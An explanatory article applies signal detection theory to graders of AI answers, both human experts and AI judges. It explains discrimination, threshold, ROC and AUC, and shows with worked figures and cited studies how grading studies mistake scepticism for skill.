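# Do expert graders recognise wrong AI answers better, or only reject more answers?

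## Grading as a decision with two separate parts

Developers of AI systems employ graders, people who judge whether the systems' answers are right or wrong. Some graders are experts in the subject, such as physicians who read medical answers, and others are laypeople. Experts cost more, and developers usually hire them because they should notice errors that laypeople miss.

Developers use graders' verdicts to train a model by rewarding it for the kinds of answers that graders accept. The reward is either the verdict itself or the prediction of a second model trained on the verdicts. A wrong answer that graders accept therefore gets the same reward as a right one, and a right answer that they reject gets none.

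Suppose an expert and a layperson grade the same set of answers, and the expert rejects 75% of the wrong ones while the layperson rejects 50%. The expert may have noticed flaws that the layperson missed, or may have noticed nothing extra and rejected more answers of every kind. A high rejection rate on wrong answers doesn't by itself show skill, since a grader who rejected everything unread would reject 100% of them. To distinguish the two explanations, we also need to know how many right answers each grader rejected.

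Signal detection theory, a mathematical account of yes-or-no decisions on uncertain evidence, separates how well graders recognise wrong answers from how readily they reject answers in general. It has roots in radar, where an operator must decide whether a blip on a noisy screen is an aircraft. Acoustics Today (2021) traces the theory to the Electronic Defense Group at the University of Michigan in the 1950s. Wesley Peterson and Ted Birdsall wrote mathematical papers there on ideal detectors, and Spike Tanner applied the ideas to psychophysics, the study of how physical stimuli produce sensations. David Green, then a graduate student, and John Swets, a new assistant professor, helped to build this work into a general theory of how people detect faint stimuli. Earlier researchers had relied mainly on how often listeners reported a tone that was present, with rough corrections for tones reported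 in silence.

Green and Swets published the standard book, *Signal Detection Theory and Psychophysics*, in 1966. By 1999, a social science index listed over 2,000 references to it, and psychologists had applied the method to memory research, lie detection, jury decisions and factory inspection (Stanislaw and Todorov, *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*). More recently, *A Signal Detection Approach to Understanding the Identification of Fake News* applied it to how people judge whether news is real.

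### From an impression to a verdict

A grader who reads an answer forms an impression of how wrong it looks. A physician reading a reply about drug doses, for example, may notice an odd figure, a missing caution and a correct drug name. In the theory, these details add up to one number, which is higher the more wrong the answer looks.

Wrong answers look worse than right ones on average, but some errors sit in fluent, plausible text, and some right answers are clumsy or surprising. The grader's attention also wanders, so the same answer may look worse on one day than on another. If answers are plotted by how wrong they look, the right and wrong answers form two overlapping humps, with the wrong answers further along the scale. In the standard version of this model, both humps are normal distributions (bell curves) of equal width.

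The grader then picks a cutoff on the scale and rejects whatever looks worse. Because of the overlap, any cutoff leads to some mistakes. Swets, Dawes and Monahan (2000), in *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions*, illustrate this with invented figures for glaucoma, an eye disease that tends to raise the pressure in the eye. The pressure ranges from 0 to 40 units in healthy eyes and from 10 to 50 in diseased ones, so any cutoff misses some diseased eyes, flags some healthy ones, or both.

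Four outcomes are possible. The table gives the traditional names in brackets.

| | Grader rejects | Grader accepts |
|---|---|---|
| **Answer is wrong** | caught error (hit) | missed error (miss) |
| **Answer is right** | false rejection (false alarm) | sound acceptance (correct rejection) |

In the traditional terminology, the signal to detect is a wrong answer, so a "correct rejection" is, confusingly, a right answer that the grader accepts. An answer goes in the top or bottom row according to its reference label, the verdict of right or wrong that researchers use to score the graders.

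The catch rate is the share of wrong answers that a grader rejects, and the false rejection rate is the share of right answers that the same grader rejects. These two rates determine the other two cells in the table, because each row must sum to 100%.

### Discrimination and threshold

The two rates determine two other quantities. Discrimination, written d′ and pronounced "d prime", is the distance between the peaks of the two humps in standard deviations. The acceptance threshold, written c, is the point where the grader switches from rejecting answers to accepting them.

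Calculating them requires one function, z(p), which gives the point on a standard bell curve (mean 0, standard deviation 1) that has a proportion p of the area to its left. For example, z(0.50) is 0, z(0.75) is about 0.67 and z(0.20) is about −0.84.

Place the peak for right answers at 0 and the peak for wrong answers at d′, and let the grader reject everything beyond a point t. The false rejection rate is the part of the right-answer curve beyond t, which means that t = −z(false rejection rate). The catch rate is the part of the wrong-answer curve beyond the same point, which means that t = d′ − z(catch rate). Both expressions describe one point, so setting them equal gives

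d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false rejection rate).

The neutral place for the line is halfway between the peaks, at d′/2, and c is the distance of t from there:

c = −½[z(catch rate) + z(false rejection rate)].

A grader with c = 0 misses wrong answers and rejects right ones at equal rates. If c is negative, the line has moved towards the right answers, and the grader is sceptical enough to reject an answer on a slight doubt. If c is positive, the grader is lenient and rejects only answers that look badly wrong. Higher standards therefore mean a lower c, because c measures how wrong an answer must look before the grader rejects it.

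Anyone comparing published values has to check the convention first. Swets and colleagues call a threshold "lenient" when a doctor needs little evidence to report a disease, which corresponds to a sceptical grader here. Stanislaw and Todorov note that some researchers drop the minus sign from c. *Beyond AI advice* (2026), a study of how people respond to advice from AI, counts accepting correct advice as a hit and accepting incorrect advice as a false alarm. Swapping the roles of right and wrong in this way leaves d′ unchanged and reverses the sign of c, because z(1 − p) = −z(p).

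We will assume that the layperson in the opening puzzle has a false rejection rate of 20%, and consider two different people who might have produced the expert's 75%.

| Grader | Catch rate | False rejection rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layperson | 50% | 20% | 0.84 | +0.42 |
| Sceptic | 75% | 43% | 0.85 | −0.25 |
| Discriminating expert | 75% | 20% | 1.52 | +0.08 |

The sceptic and the discriminating expert both catch three errors in four, so only their grades on right answers distinguish them. The sceptic has the same discrimination as the layperson, apart from rounding, but a much lower threshold for rejecting an answer. The layperson could also catch three errors in four by rejecting on weaker suspicion, but would then reject about 43% of the right answers, as the sceptic does. The discriminating expert catches as many errors while rejecting no more right answers per hundred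 than the layperson does at the original threshold.

*Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) contains a real case of the same pattern, with AI models as the judges. Claude Opus 4.8 flagged 96.2% of the AI-generated portraits, compared with 84.7% for human observers, but it also called 68.2% of the real photographs AI-generated, compared with 14.3% for the humans. By the formulas above, d′ is roughly 1.3 for the model and 2.1 for the humans, so the model was considerably worse at telling the two kinds of picture apart, even though it caught more of the fakes. Other models in the study did overtake young adults on d′, with values up to 3.4, but they also leaned towards answering "AI-generated". Claude Fable 5, for example, caught every AI portrait but misjudged 22.7% of the real photographs.

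### All the thresholds at once

One pair of rates shows a grader at one threshold. Let the threshold slide from one end of the scale to the other and the pairs trace a curve, the receiver operating characteristic or ROC curve, with the false rejection rate on the horizontal axis and the catch rate on the vertical. It starts at the corner where the grader accepts everything and ends at the corner where the grader rejects everything. Writing Φ for the function that undoes z, the curve is

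catch rate = Φ(d′ + z(false rejection rate)).

The layperson catches 50% of wrong answers and rejects 20% of right ones. The sceptic catches 75% and rejects 43%, which is roughly on the same curve. The expert's curve is higher throughout. An expert who rejected as many right answers as the sceptic would catch 91% of the wrong ones.

Swets and colleagues describe the same trade-off in breast cancer screening. A radiologist who calls for further action whenever the probability of cancer exceeds 5% might find 80 of every 100 cancers and wrongly alarm 20 of every 100 healthy women. Lowering the cutoff to 2% changes those figures to 95 and 50. Swets and colleagues leave readers to judge by eye whether the two pairs lie on one curve. They very nearly do, since the formula gives d′ values of 1.68 and 1.64. The radiologist therefore finds more cancers at the lower cutoff without reading mammograms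 any better.

The area under the ROC curve, or AUC, summarises the curve in a single number. It runs from 0.5 for a grader who cannot tell right from wrong answers to 1 for one who never confuses them. The AUC equals the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer looks worse to the grader than a randomly chosen right one. Landy derives this equality in the handbook chapter *Signal Detection Theory*. If the threshold is set at the apparent wrongness of one wrong answer, the share of right answers that look better is the chance that this wrong answer looks worse than a randomly chosen right one. Averaging these chances over all the wrong answers gives the area under the curve, added up in thin horizontal strips.

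For bell curves of equal width, AUC = Φ(d′/√2). The formula includes √2 because a comparison involves two noisy impressions, and the difference between them varies more than either does alone. The layperson's AUC is 0.72, the sceptic's 0.73 and the expert's 0.86.

W. J. Youden proposed a simpler measure, J, in 1950 for rating diagnostic tests. It is the catch rate minus the false rejection rate. Weisstein's *Youden's J Statistic* describes its largest value as the greatest height of the ROC curve above the diagonal, which represents pure guessing. J doesn't require bell curves or z, and it penalises a grader who rejects everything. In the example, J is 0.30 for the layperson, 0.32 for the sceptic and 0.55 for the expert, which seems fair.

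But J changes with the threshold. If the layperson became lenient enough to reject only 5% of right answers, the catch rate would fall to 21% and J to 0.16, about half its former value, even though discrimination would be unchanged. Stanislaw and Todorov list J (as the hit rate "corrected" by the false-alarm rate) with the catch rate, the false rejection rate and the percentage of correct verdicts among the measures that mix discrimination and threshold.

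The percentage of correct verdicts misleads more people than J does because it looks harmless. In *Signal Detection Theory*, an article for the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, Wixted (2026) imagines two people judging whether they have seen each face in a memory test before, when half the faces are old and half are new. One person recognises 84% of the old faces and wrongly "recognises" 16% of the new ones, for 84% correct. The other says "old" far more readily, with rates of 98% and 50%, for 74% correct. Both have a d′ of about 2.0, so the ten-point gap comes entirely from how readily each person says "old".

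### Why scepticism is not a fault

The evidence doesn't determine the threshold, so the grader has to choose one. A sensible choice depends on how common wrong answers are and how bad each kind of mistake is. Landy gives the example of airport baggage screening. A false alarm annoys a passenger, while a miss may put a bomb on a plane, so the screener has a reason to open a bag on slight suspicion. The screener has to weigh that against the fact that almost no bags contain bombs, which is a reason to demand strong evidence.

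Peterson, Birdsall and Fox worked out the best compromise in 1954. In the language of grading, it starts from the quantity

β = (share of right answers ÷ share of wrong answers) × (loss from rejecting a right answer ÷ loss from accepting a wrong one).

Each loss is the value of the correct verdict minus the value of the mistaken one. The grader should reject an answer when a wrong answer is more than β times as likely as a right one to look the way it does. On the scale used here, the best threshold is c = ln β ÷ d′. *Affective Bias Through the Lens of Signal Detection Theory* gives the same form.

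Judged by this formula, the layperson and the sceptic seem more alike than their catch rates suggest. If both consider the two kinds of mistake equally bad, the layperson's threshold is right for someone who expects 41% of the answers to be wrong, and the sceptic's for someone who expects 55%. Two people who are equally good at telling right answers from wrong ones can therefore have catch rates of 50% and 75% just because they disagree modestly about how reliable the AI system is. Whichever of them has the better estimate of the share of wrong answers has the better threshold.

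High stakes move the best line further towards rejection, especially for graders who discriminate poorly, because the shift is inversely proportional to d′. Suppose that half the answers are wrong and that accepting a wrong one does twice the harm of rejecting a right one. The layperson should then catch 89% of the wrong answers, which means rejecting 66% of the right ones. The discriminating expert should also catch about 89%, but needs to reject only 38% of the right answers. So a very high rejection rate can be reasonable for a grader who knows that they discriminate poorly and that missed errors are dangerous.

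In the experiments Landy reviews, observers usually move their thresholds in the right direction when the payoffs or the proportion of signals change, but not as far as the formula requires. Instructions also move thresholds. Stanislaw and Todorov cite research on juries in which the wording of "reasonable doubt" changed the willingness to convict but not the ability to tell guilty defendants from innocent ones. They also describe how radiologists in the 1940s were disturbed to find that they disagreed about the same X-rays, partly because they had different thresholds. Radiologists were then told to read every image once with a low threshold for suspicion, and to read the suspicious ones again with a high threshold.

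Training can change either quantity, and the course itself doesn't make clear which. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026) reports a session that showed participants 50 AI-generated images and only 7 real ones, which could easily have taught them just to answer "AI" more often. Their d′ rose by 0.36, while c fell by 0.12, a shift towards calling images AI-generated that was too small to distinguish from chance. The analysts mostly got better at telling the images apart, which the researchers could establish only because the test included real photographs as well as generated images.

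## How grading studies mistake scepticism for skill

Many studies of graders lack the safeguard used in the analysts' test, so a change in the graders' threshold for rejecting answers can look like a change in skill. Six faults in design or reporting can cause this confusion, and each has a remedy.

### No right answers on the test

The most obvious mistake a study can make is to give graders only wrong answers, or to give them both right and wrong answers but report only the catch rate. The sceptic and the discriminating expert would then both score 75%.

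Research on misinformation provides real examples. *Mean rating difference scores are poor measures of discernment* (Higham, Modirrousta-Galian and Seabrooke, 2023) describes a test of a short YouTube video that explained a manipulative technique, such as the false dichotomy. People who had watched the video were better at naming the technique in a later statement. But every statement in the test was manipulative, so the results could not show whether viewers had also started to see manipulation where there was none. In *Investigating the long-term impact of misinformation interventions in upper secondary education*, students with high scores for open-minded thinking gave both false and true news lower reliability ratings than their classmates did, so a test with only false items would have made them look skilled.

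The opposite omission misled some researchers who study police line-ups. Witnesses who see people one at a time pick fewer innocent stand-ins than witnesses who see everyone together, so these researchers concluded that the one-at-a-time method was better. Cédric Batailler and colleagues recount in *A Signal Detection Approach to Understanding the Identification of Fake News* that later analyses traced the difference to the witnesses' threshold for picking someone. Witnesses who saw people one at a time were more reluctant to pick anyone and, if anything, worse at telling the guilty from the innocent.

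To separate skill from scepticism, a study needs right answers that match the wrong ones in topic, length and polish. Poorly matched ones are of little use, as an early study of the browser game Bad News shows. Players spread invented news to learn the tricks of people who do it in earnest. More than 14,000 players rated headlines before and after the game, and seemed to get better at telling true from false. However, Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2025), in *Re-examining the bad news game*, point out that the researchers had made up the false headlines, whereas the true ones had been widely reported. Players rated the true headlines near the top of the scale before they had even played. Right answers that are so easy to accept can't show how often a grader would wrongly reject harder ones. A better match for a wrong answer about drug doses is a right answer from the same AI system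 to a similar question.

### Reflective readers and fake news

Psychologists who study fake news have also had to ask whether careful readers recognise false headlines better or only reject more headlines. In two studies that Gordon Pennycook and David Rand published in 2019, participants judged the accuracy of real and fake political headlines. They also took the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of short puzzles that measures whether people stop to think analytically. Those with higher scores rated fake headlines as less accurate, whether or not the headlines suited their politics. Pennycook and Rand concluded that people fall for fake news more because of lazy thinking than because of partisan bias.

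A low rating for fake headlines, like an expert's high catch rate, can reflect either skill or scepticism. Pennycook and Rand knew this and also reported that reflective people separated real from fake headlines better, but they had no separate measure of the threshold for calling a headline fake. Batailler and colleagues therefore calculated d′ (discrimination) and c (threshold) from the same data, which covered about 3,400 people. Reflective people discriminated better, and differences in reflection accounted for 2.6% of the variation in d′. They were also readier to call any headline fake, but this effect was much smaller (0.4% of the variation in c) and appeared in only one of the two studies. So the obvious interpretation, that reflective people are more skilled, was mostly right.

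The reanalysis changed the conclusion about partisanship more. People called headlines fake more readily when the content clashed with their politics, and this shift in threshold was larger than the effect of reflection on either the threshold or the ability to tell real headlines from fake ones. Reflective people showed the same shift as everyone else. Laziness and partisan bias, which had seemed to be rival explanations, can both be true because they act largely on different quantities. Batailler and colleagues caution that most of the effects were small and that each participant saw few headlines.

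Reflective people's judgements of headlines mostly showed skill, but in a later study their judgements of politicians' statements looked more like scepticism. It is therefore risky to assume that careful readers owe their results to skill. In *Understanding belief in political statements using a model-driven experimental approach*, Perez Santangelo and Solovey (2023) asked people to judge statements by politicians. Agreement with a statement's politics had an effect of about 0.66 on willingness to believe it and only about 0.08 on the ability to tell true from false. According to the corrected abstract in their *Author Correction* (2024), reflective people were slightly but reliably more sceptical, while the link between reflection and the ability to tell true from false was too uncertain to rely on.

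### Accuracy on a lopsided set

If a study includes right and wrong answers in unequal numbers, accuracy (the percentage of correct verdicts) gives more weight to the more common kind. When most answers are wrong, this favours graders who reject a lot, and when most are right, it favours graders who accept a lot.

F1, another popular score, has a similar weakness. It combines the catch rate with precision, the share of rejected answers that really are wrong:

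F1 = 2 × caught errors ÷ (2 × caught errors + false rejections + missed errors).

The table gives both scores for the three graders and for someone who rejects everything. The last column is balanced accuracy, the average of the catch rate and the share of right answers the grader accepts.

| Grader | Accuracy, 80% wrong | Accuracy, 20% wrong | F1, 80% wrong | F1, 20% wrong | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
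| Layperson | 56% | 74% | 0.65 | 0.43 | 65% |
| Sceptic | 71% | 61% | 0.81 | 0.43 | 66% |
| Discriminating expert | 76% | 79% | 0.83 | 0.59 | 78% |
| Rejects everything | 80% | 20% | 0.89 | 0.33 | 50% |

The sceptic and the layperson discriminate equally well, and each grades the same way whatever the share of wrong answers. Yet the sceptic beats the layperson by 15 points when 80% of the answers are wrong and loses by 13 when 20% are. The lead switches when about 48% are wrong. On the mostly wrong set, the person who rejects everything beats even the discriminating expert on both scores.

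Researchers often test expert graders on questions that are hard for AI systems, so many of the answers are wrong. If the experts are more sceptical than laypeople, they will score higher on such a set even if they know nothing extra. On a strong system's answers, which are mostly right, the same scepticism would make them look worse than laypeople.

*Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from work at Meta, comparing two judges, A and B, on 1,000 AI responses, of which 83 broke the rules. Judge A caught 76% of the violations and wrongly flagged 15% of the acceptable responses, while judge B caught 57% and wrongly flagged 8%. B had the higher accuracy, 90% to 85%, and the higher F1 score. A judge who flagged nothing would have had an accuracy of almost 92%. A had the higher balanced accuracy, 0.81 to 0.75.

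Collot and colleagues recommend balanced accuracy, which ranks judges in the same order as Youden's J and doesn't depend on the share of wrong answers. In 75% of their 100,000 simulated choices among three judges, balanced accuracy picked the judge that ranked AI models best, compared with 68% for accuracy and 62% for F1. But balanced accuracy still depends on the judge's threshold. The counts for the two Meta judges give a d′ of 1.76 for A and 1.60 for B, so they discriminate almost equally well. If B flagged acceptable responses as often as A does, it would catch about 71% of violations, and more than half of A's lead would disappear. The full remedy is to use equal numbers of right and wrong answers, or to report the catch rate and the false rejection rate separately, so that readers can work out both discrimination and threshold.

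Calibration, the match between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right, can't replace them either. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) compared two language models on general-knowledge questions. Llama-3-Instruct had the smaller calibration error, 0.089 against Mistral's 0.112, but Mistral discriminated better, scoring 1.97 against 1.39 on a measure related to d′.

### Average ratings

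In many studies, graders rate each answer on a scale, such as 1 (certainly wrong) to 7 (certainly right), instead of giving a verdict, and researchers compare the average ratings. If experts give wrong answers a lower average than laypeople do, they may see the flaws better or may just mark everything down. Researchers often subtract the average for wrong answers from the average for right ones to try to cancel out any general harshness, but this doesn't work.

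Two graders can make identical judgements and still seem to differ in discernment when it is measured by the gap between their average ratings for right and wrong answers. For example, two graders might accept the same answers, 80% of the right ones and 50% of the wrong ones. The first is cautious with numbers and gives 5 to answers that seem acceptable and 3 to those that don't. That grader's averages are 4.6 for right answers and 4.0 for wrong ones, a gap of 0.6. The second gives 7 and 1, so the averages are 5.8 and 4.0, and the measured gap is three times as large, at 1.8.

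A change in threshold also alters the gap, even if d′ stays the same. If the second grader becomes more lenient and rejects only 5% of right answers and 21% of wrong ones, the averages for right and wrong answers rise to 6.7 and 5.7, and the gap shrinks from 1.8 to 1.0.

Higham and colleagues show the same thing for raters who use all seven points. In their model, true and false headlines always lie one standard deviation apart. The gap in ratings is 1.0 for a rater who spreads ratings across the scale, 1.2 for a more sceptical rater and 2.2 for one who gives mostly 1s and 7s. The AUC varies by less than 0.02 across the three because it uses only the order of the ratings and treats each point on the scale as a possible threshold. The remedy is to calculate the AUC from the individual ratings.

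Separating scepticism from skill can change a study's conclusion. In *Technique-based inoculation against real-world misinformation* (Roozenbeek, Traberg and van der Linden, 2022), 1,216 people rated seven fake posts and two true ones before and after playing the game Bad News. Ratings fell for both kinds of post but fell further for the fake ones, which suggested that the game improves discernment. When Higham and colleagues reanalysed the ratings, they found that the AUC, a measure of discernment, had risen only from 0.82 to 0.83, which could easily be chance. Scepticism had clearly risen, from 0.11 to 0.25 on an index that runs from −1 to 1.

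Even very large samples don't remove the problem. *Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025) pooled 303 results from 194,438 people in 40 countries. People rated true news well above false news, but they also leaned towards disbelief, making larger errors on true news than on false. The size of this lean varied with the rating scale, from 0.51 standard deviations in studies with a four-point scale to about 0.2 with a yes-or-no question and roughly zero with a seven-point scale. Those studies also differed in other ways, so the scale may not explain all of the variation. Pfänder and Altay worked mostly from average ratings, but the main findings held up in the studies for which they had raw data and could calculate d′ and c.

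### AI judges and payment experts

Developers increasingly use language models as graders, and often check them by comparing their average scores with those of experts. *Understanding LLM Evaluator Behavior* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study from Visa Research, made this comparison. Five leading models each explained which kinds of merchant carry a low or high risk of fraud, refunds and disputed payments. The same five models and 26 experts from the payments industry then scored all five explanations out of 10. The models' scores were on average 0.46 points higher than the experts'.

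Wang and colleagues fairly describe the AI judges' marks as more lenient, but they also treat closeness to the experts' scores as a sign of realistic judgement. The experts' averages for the five accounts ranged from 7.7 to 8.9, with a mean of about 8.3. A judge that gave every account 8.3 without reading it would match the experts on average but couldn't tell a good account from a bad one. A judge that added 0.46 to each of the experts' averages would rank the accounts exactly as they did. The gap therefore doesn't show whether the experts or the models discriminate better.

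Higham once produced a larger gap than this with his own marking. He moved from Canada, where undergraduate essays averaged about 70%, to Britain, where they averaged nearer 62%. His first batch of marks was far too high by British standards, so he lowered them, though he still thought the same essays were good and the same ones poor.

Wang and colleagues also compared the risk levels that the models gave merchants against four years of payment records, and four of the five models matched the records better than chance. But this tested the models as writers of the accounts, not as judges of them. To compare the models with the experts as judges, the researchers could use the records to label individual risk claims as right or wrong, then count how many of each kind the models and the experts reject.

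### Different answers or different tasks

How well a grader tells right answers from wrong ones, measured by d′, depends on the answers as well as on the grader. Subtle errors are harder for everyone to spot than crude ones. If experts grade specialist questions while laypeople grade everyday ones, a difference in d′ between the groups may come from the questions.

Research on the game Bad News has this problem in a simple form. One study gave 1,002 people in India eight headlines before the game and eight different ones after it. Discrimination improved by 0.45 standard deviations, even when other researchers reanalysed the ratings with ROC curves. But everyone saw the two sets in the same order, so the second may just have been easier. Seabrooke and colleagues repeated the study with 150 Indian participants and swapped the sets for about half of them. Discrimination didn't improve overall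 or among those who saw the original order, so the result casts doubt on the gain but doesn't prove that the headlines caused it. Each set also had only two true headlines, so any estimate of how often people reject true news is very rough.

In their second experiment, Roozenbeek and colleagues swapped the sets of headlines and found that the result depended on the set. Players rated the false headlines in one set lower after the game than before it, at 2.41 compared with 2.66. The average for the other set hardly changed, at 2.40 and 2.36. A researcher who used only the first set would have reported an effect that didn't appear in the second.

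Researchers can fix this by giving experts and laypeople the same answers, or by assigning answers to both groups at random if there are too many for everyone to grade. Both groups must also do the same task. An expert who decides whether an answer is safe to show a patient has reason to use a stricter threshold than a layperson who decides whether it seems accurate. Extra time or permission to look things up may also help graders tell right answers from wrong ones. If only the experts have these advantages, the resulting improvement shouldn't count as expertise.

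### An answer key written by experts

To measure a catch rate, researchers first need to know which answers are wrong, and in specialist subjects a panel of experts usually decides. Graders from the same profession as the panel may share its mistakes, and the study will then count those mistakes as skill.

Suppose that 50 of 100 answers are wrong. An expert and a layperson each reject 40 of the wrong answers and 12 of the right ones, so both have a d′ of 1.55. But the panel has labelled 10 of the right answers as wrong because they depart from customary practice. The expert, who has the same training as the panel, rejects all 10 of these and 2 other right answers. The layperson rejects 2 of the 10 and 10 other right answers.

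| | Expert | Layperson |
|---|---|---|
| True catch rate | 40 of 50 | 40 of 50 |
| True false rejection rate | 12 of 50 | 12 of 50 |
| True d′ | 1.55 | 1.55 |
| Catch rate by the panel's labels | 50 of 60 | 42 of 60 |
| False rejection rate by the panel's labels | 2 of 40 | 10 of 40 |
| d′ by the panel's labels | 2.61 | 1.20 |

Ten wrong labels in a hundred make two equally good graders look very different. Calculating d′ can't correct this, because it is calculated as if every label were correct.

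Measures of agreement between graders don't help either. Collot and colleagues point out that statistics such as Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for chance agreement, measure how consistently two people grade. Two experts with the same blind spot can agree perfectly and both be wrong.

The best reference labels come from something other than expert opinion, such as a biopsy, a payment record, a computer-checked proof or an error the researchers planted. Where only experts can judge, a panel of them should set the labels, and it should be separate from the graders, with more time and better sources. Researchers can also repeat the analysis without the answers the panel disagreed on. This shows how much the result depends on disputed labels, though it won't reveal a mistake the whole panel shares.

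### Graders who expect errors

A grader's best threshold for rejecting an answer depends on how many answers they expect to be wrong, and a study's design can unintentionally change that expectation. A physician invited to "help find dangerous errors in medical AI" will probably expect many errors, while a layperson asked to rate some chatbot answers may expect few.

Suppose two laypeople both have a d′ of 0.84, consider accepting a wrong answer as bad as rejecting a right one, and use the formula for the best threshold. The one who expects 80% of answers to be wrong would catch 98% of the errors and reject 89% of the right answers. The one who expects 20% would catch 11% of the errors and reject 2% of the right answers. Real graders shift their thresholds less than they would under the formula, but a fraction of this shift would be enough to create a gap between experts and laypeople.

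Graders can also form an expectation from the answers themselves. Graham, Skov and colleagues (2023), in *Mixed News about the Bad News Game*, cite an experiment in which the game raised people's trust in true items when true and false items were equally common, but not when most items were false. They suggest that a mostly false set may change how people respond in general.

Instructions can have a similar effect on language models. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026), researchers varied the standing instructions of 13 models and recorded whether the models complied with or refused requests. The type of instruction had an effect size of 0.29 on the threshold and 0.08 on discrimination, on a scale from 0 to 1.

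To avoid this mistake, researchers should give experts and non-experts the same instructions and the same share of wrong answers, and tell them what that share is. This compares the groups under equal conditions. Researchers can run a second test, with the usual instructions and a realistic share of errors, to measure the threshold experts use for rejecting answers at work.

### When the catch rate is enough

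Some people will say it makes no difference whether a high catch rate comes from skill or suspicion. If a chatbot can produce another answer in seconds, rejecting a right one does almost no harm, whereas accepting a wrong one could injure a patient. Batailler and colleagues mention a similar idea in research on misinformation, that a healthy scepticism may protect people from false claims.

How far this is true depends on the share of wrong answers. Compared with the layperson, the sceptic catches 25 more of every 100 wrong answers and rejects 23 more of every 100 right ones. If half the answers are wrong, the sceptic is the better choice as long as a missed error does at least 0.92 times as much harm as a false rejection. If only 5% are wrong, a missed error has to do more than 17 times as much harm. This is why Seabrooke and colleagues worry about training that makes people more sceptical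 of all news. Most people see far more true news than false, so they have much more true news to reject by mistake.

The argument also fails when taken to its limit. If false rejections did no harm, the best policy would be to reject every answer, and there would be no reason to employ a grader. The catch rate alone can identify the better grader only if something else, such as a quota, stops graders from rejecting freely. If every grader must reject exactly 40 of the same 100 answers, the one who catches the most errors also has the fewest false rejections. Requiring graders to name the specific error, and someone else to confirm it, has a similar effect because graders no longer get credit for rejecting answers on suspicion alone.

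Without a limit on false rejections, a high catch rate may show that a grader is useful for a particular job, but it doesn't show that the job needs an expert. A developer who can tolerate many false rejections could hire laypeople for less and ask them to reject any answer they doubt even slightly.

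## Estimating discrimination and threshold from real grades

Even a study that avoids all these faults produces only a few counts for each grader. Researchers have to convert those counts into d′ (discrimination) and c (threshold), then work out how far to trust the estimates.

### From counts to d′ and c

A grader who rejects 15 of 20 wrong answers and 4 of 20 right ones has the same rates as the discriminating expert, 75% and 20%, so d′ is 1.52 and c is +0.08. If another grader catches the same 15 errors but rejects none of the right answers, the false rejection rate is 0, z(0) is minus infinity, and d′ is infinite. Nobody discriminates infinitely well, and a longer test would probably have included a right answer that this grader would have rejected.

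The usual remedy is the log-linear correction, which Hautus proposed in 1995. Researchers add 0.5 to the number of wrong answers rejected and 0.5 to the number of right answers rejected, then add 1 to the total number of answers of each kind. The second grader's rates become 15.5/21 and 0.5/21, or 73.8% and 2.4%, which gives a d′ of 2.62 and a c of +0.67. To keep graders comparable, researchers should correct every grader's counts, even those without a zero. The first grader's d′ then drops from 1.52 to 1.43.

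A corrected score depends partly on how many answers the grader judged. A grader who rejects 150 of 200 wrong answers and none of 200 right ones has the same raw percentages as the second grader, but a corrected d′ of 3.48. Graders with a zero count are therefore comparable only if they judged the same number of answers.

Even without zeros, 20 answers of each kind give very rough estimates. For a catch rate H on n₁ wrong answers and a false rejection rate F on n₂ right ones, a standard approximation is

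variance of d′ ≈ H(1 − H) ÷ [n₁ φ(z(H))²] + F(1 − F) ÷ [n₂ φ(z(F))²],

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve at that point. The standard error is the square root of this variance, and the standard error of c is half as large. The table gives approximate 95% intervals for the discriminating expert and the layperson.

| Grader | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
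| Discriminating expert | 15 of 20 | 4 of 20 | 1.52 (0.65 to 2.38) | +0.08 (−0.35 to +0.52) |
| Layperson | 10 of 20 | 4 of 20 | 0.84 (0.01 to 1.67) | +0.42 (0.00 to +0.84) |

The intervals overlap too much for this test to show which of the two discriminates better. Two individuals would each have to grade about 130 wrong answers and 130 right ones for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of this size between them. Few experts will grade that many, so most studies can compare groups of graders but not individuals.

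### What confidence ratings add

Accept-or-reject verdicts give one point on a grader's ROC curve, but confidence ratings give several. Researchers calculate the two error rates as if the grader had rejected only the answers with the worst rating, then repeat the calculation for the worst two ratings, and so on up the scale. In this invented example, a grader rates 100 wrong answers and 100 right ones.

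| Rating | Wrong answers | Right answers | Catch rate, rejecting this rating or worse | False rejection rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certainly wrong | 45 | 5 | 45% | 5% | 1.52 |
| Probably wrong | 25 | 15 | 70% | 20% | 1.37 |
| Probably right | 14 | 20 | 84% | 40% | 1.25 |
| Certainly right | 16 | 60 | 100% | 100% | – |

If we plot these points and join them with straight lines, the area under the lines (the AUC) is 0.80. This calculation doesn't assume bell curves, but it gives a slightly smaller area than a smooth curve would.

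The last column shows a problem with d′. If the humps for right and wrong answers were bell curves of equal width, d′ would be the same in every row. It falls because the figures come from a model in which wrong answers vary more than right ones in how bad they look, with a standard deviation 1.25 times as large. Real answers could easily vary this way, since some errors are glaring and others almost invisible.

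The ratings also show how unequal the widths are. On a plot of z(catch rate) against z(false rejection rate), the points fall on a straight line whose slope is the standard deviation for right answers divided by that for wrong answers. Equal widths give a slope of 1, and this example gives 0.8. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* reports that human recognition memory typically has a slope of about 0.80. The three language models it tested had slopes between 0.52 and 0.84, based on how well their confidence separated their correct and incorrect answers.

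A single accept-or-reject point can't show whether the widths are equal. It consists of two rates, and the equal-width model has two unknowns, d′ and c, so the model can fit any pair of rates exactly. Estimating the slope takes at least two points, and checking that the points lie on a straight line takes at least three.

Two graders who are equally good at telling right answers from wrong ones can therefore get different d′ values just because the assumption of equal widths is false. Suppose an expert and a layperson both perceive the answers exactly as in the table, but the layperson rejects only answers that look certainly wrong, while the expert rejects every answer that doesn't look certainly right. Their verdicts give a d′ of 1.52 for the layperson and 1.25 for the expert. If right answers varied more than wrong ones, the expert would have the higher d′ instead.

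With ratings, researchers can use the AUC or replace d′ with a measure that allows for the slope s:

d_a = √(2 ÷ (1 + s²)) × [z(catch rate) − s × z(false rejection rate)].

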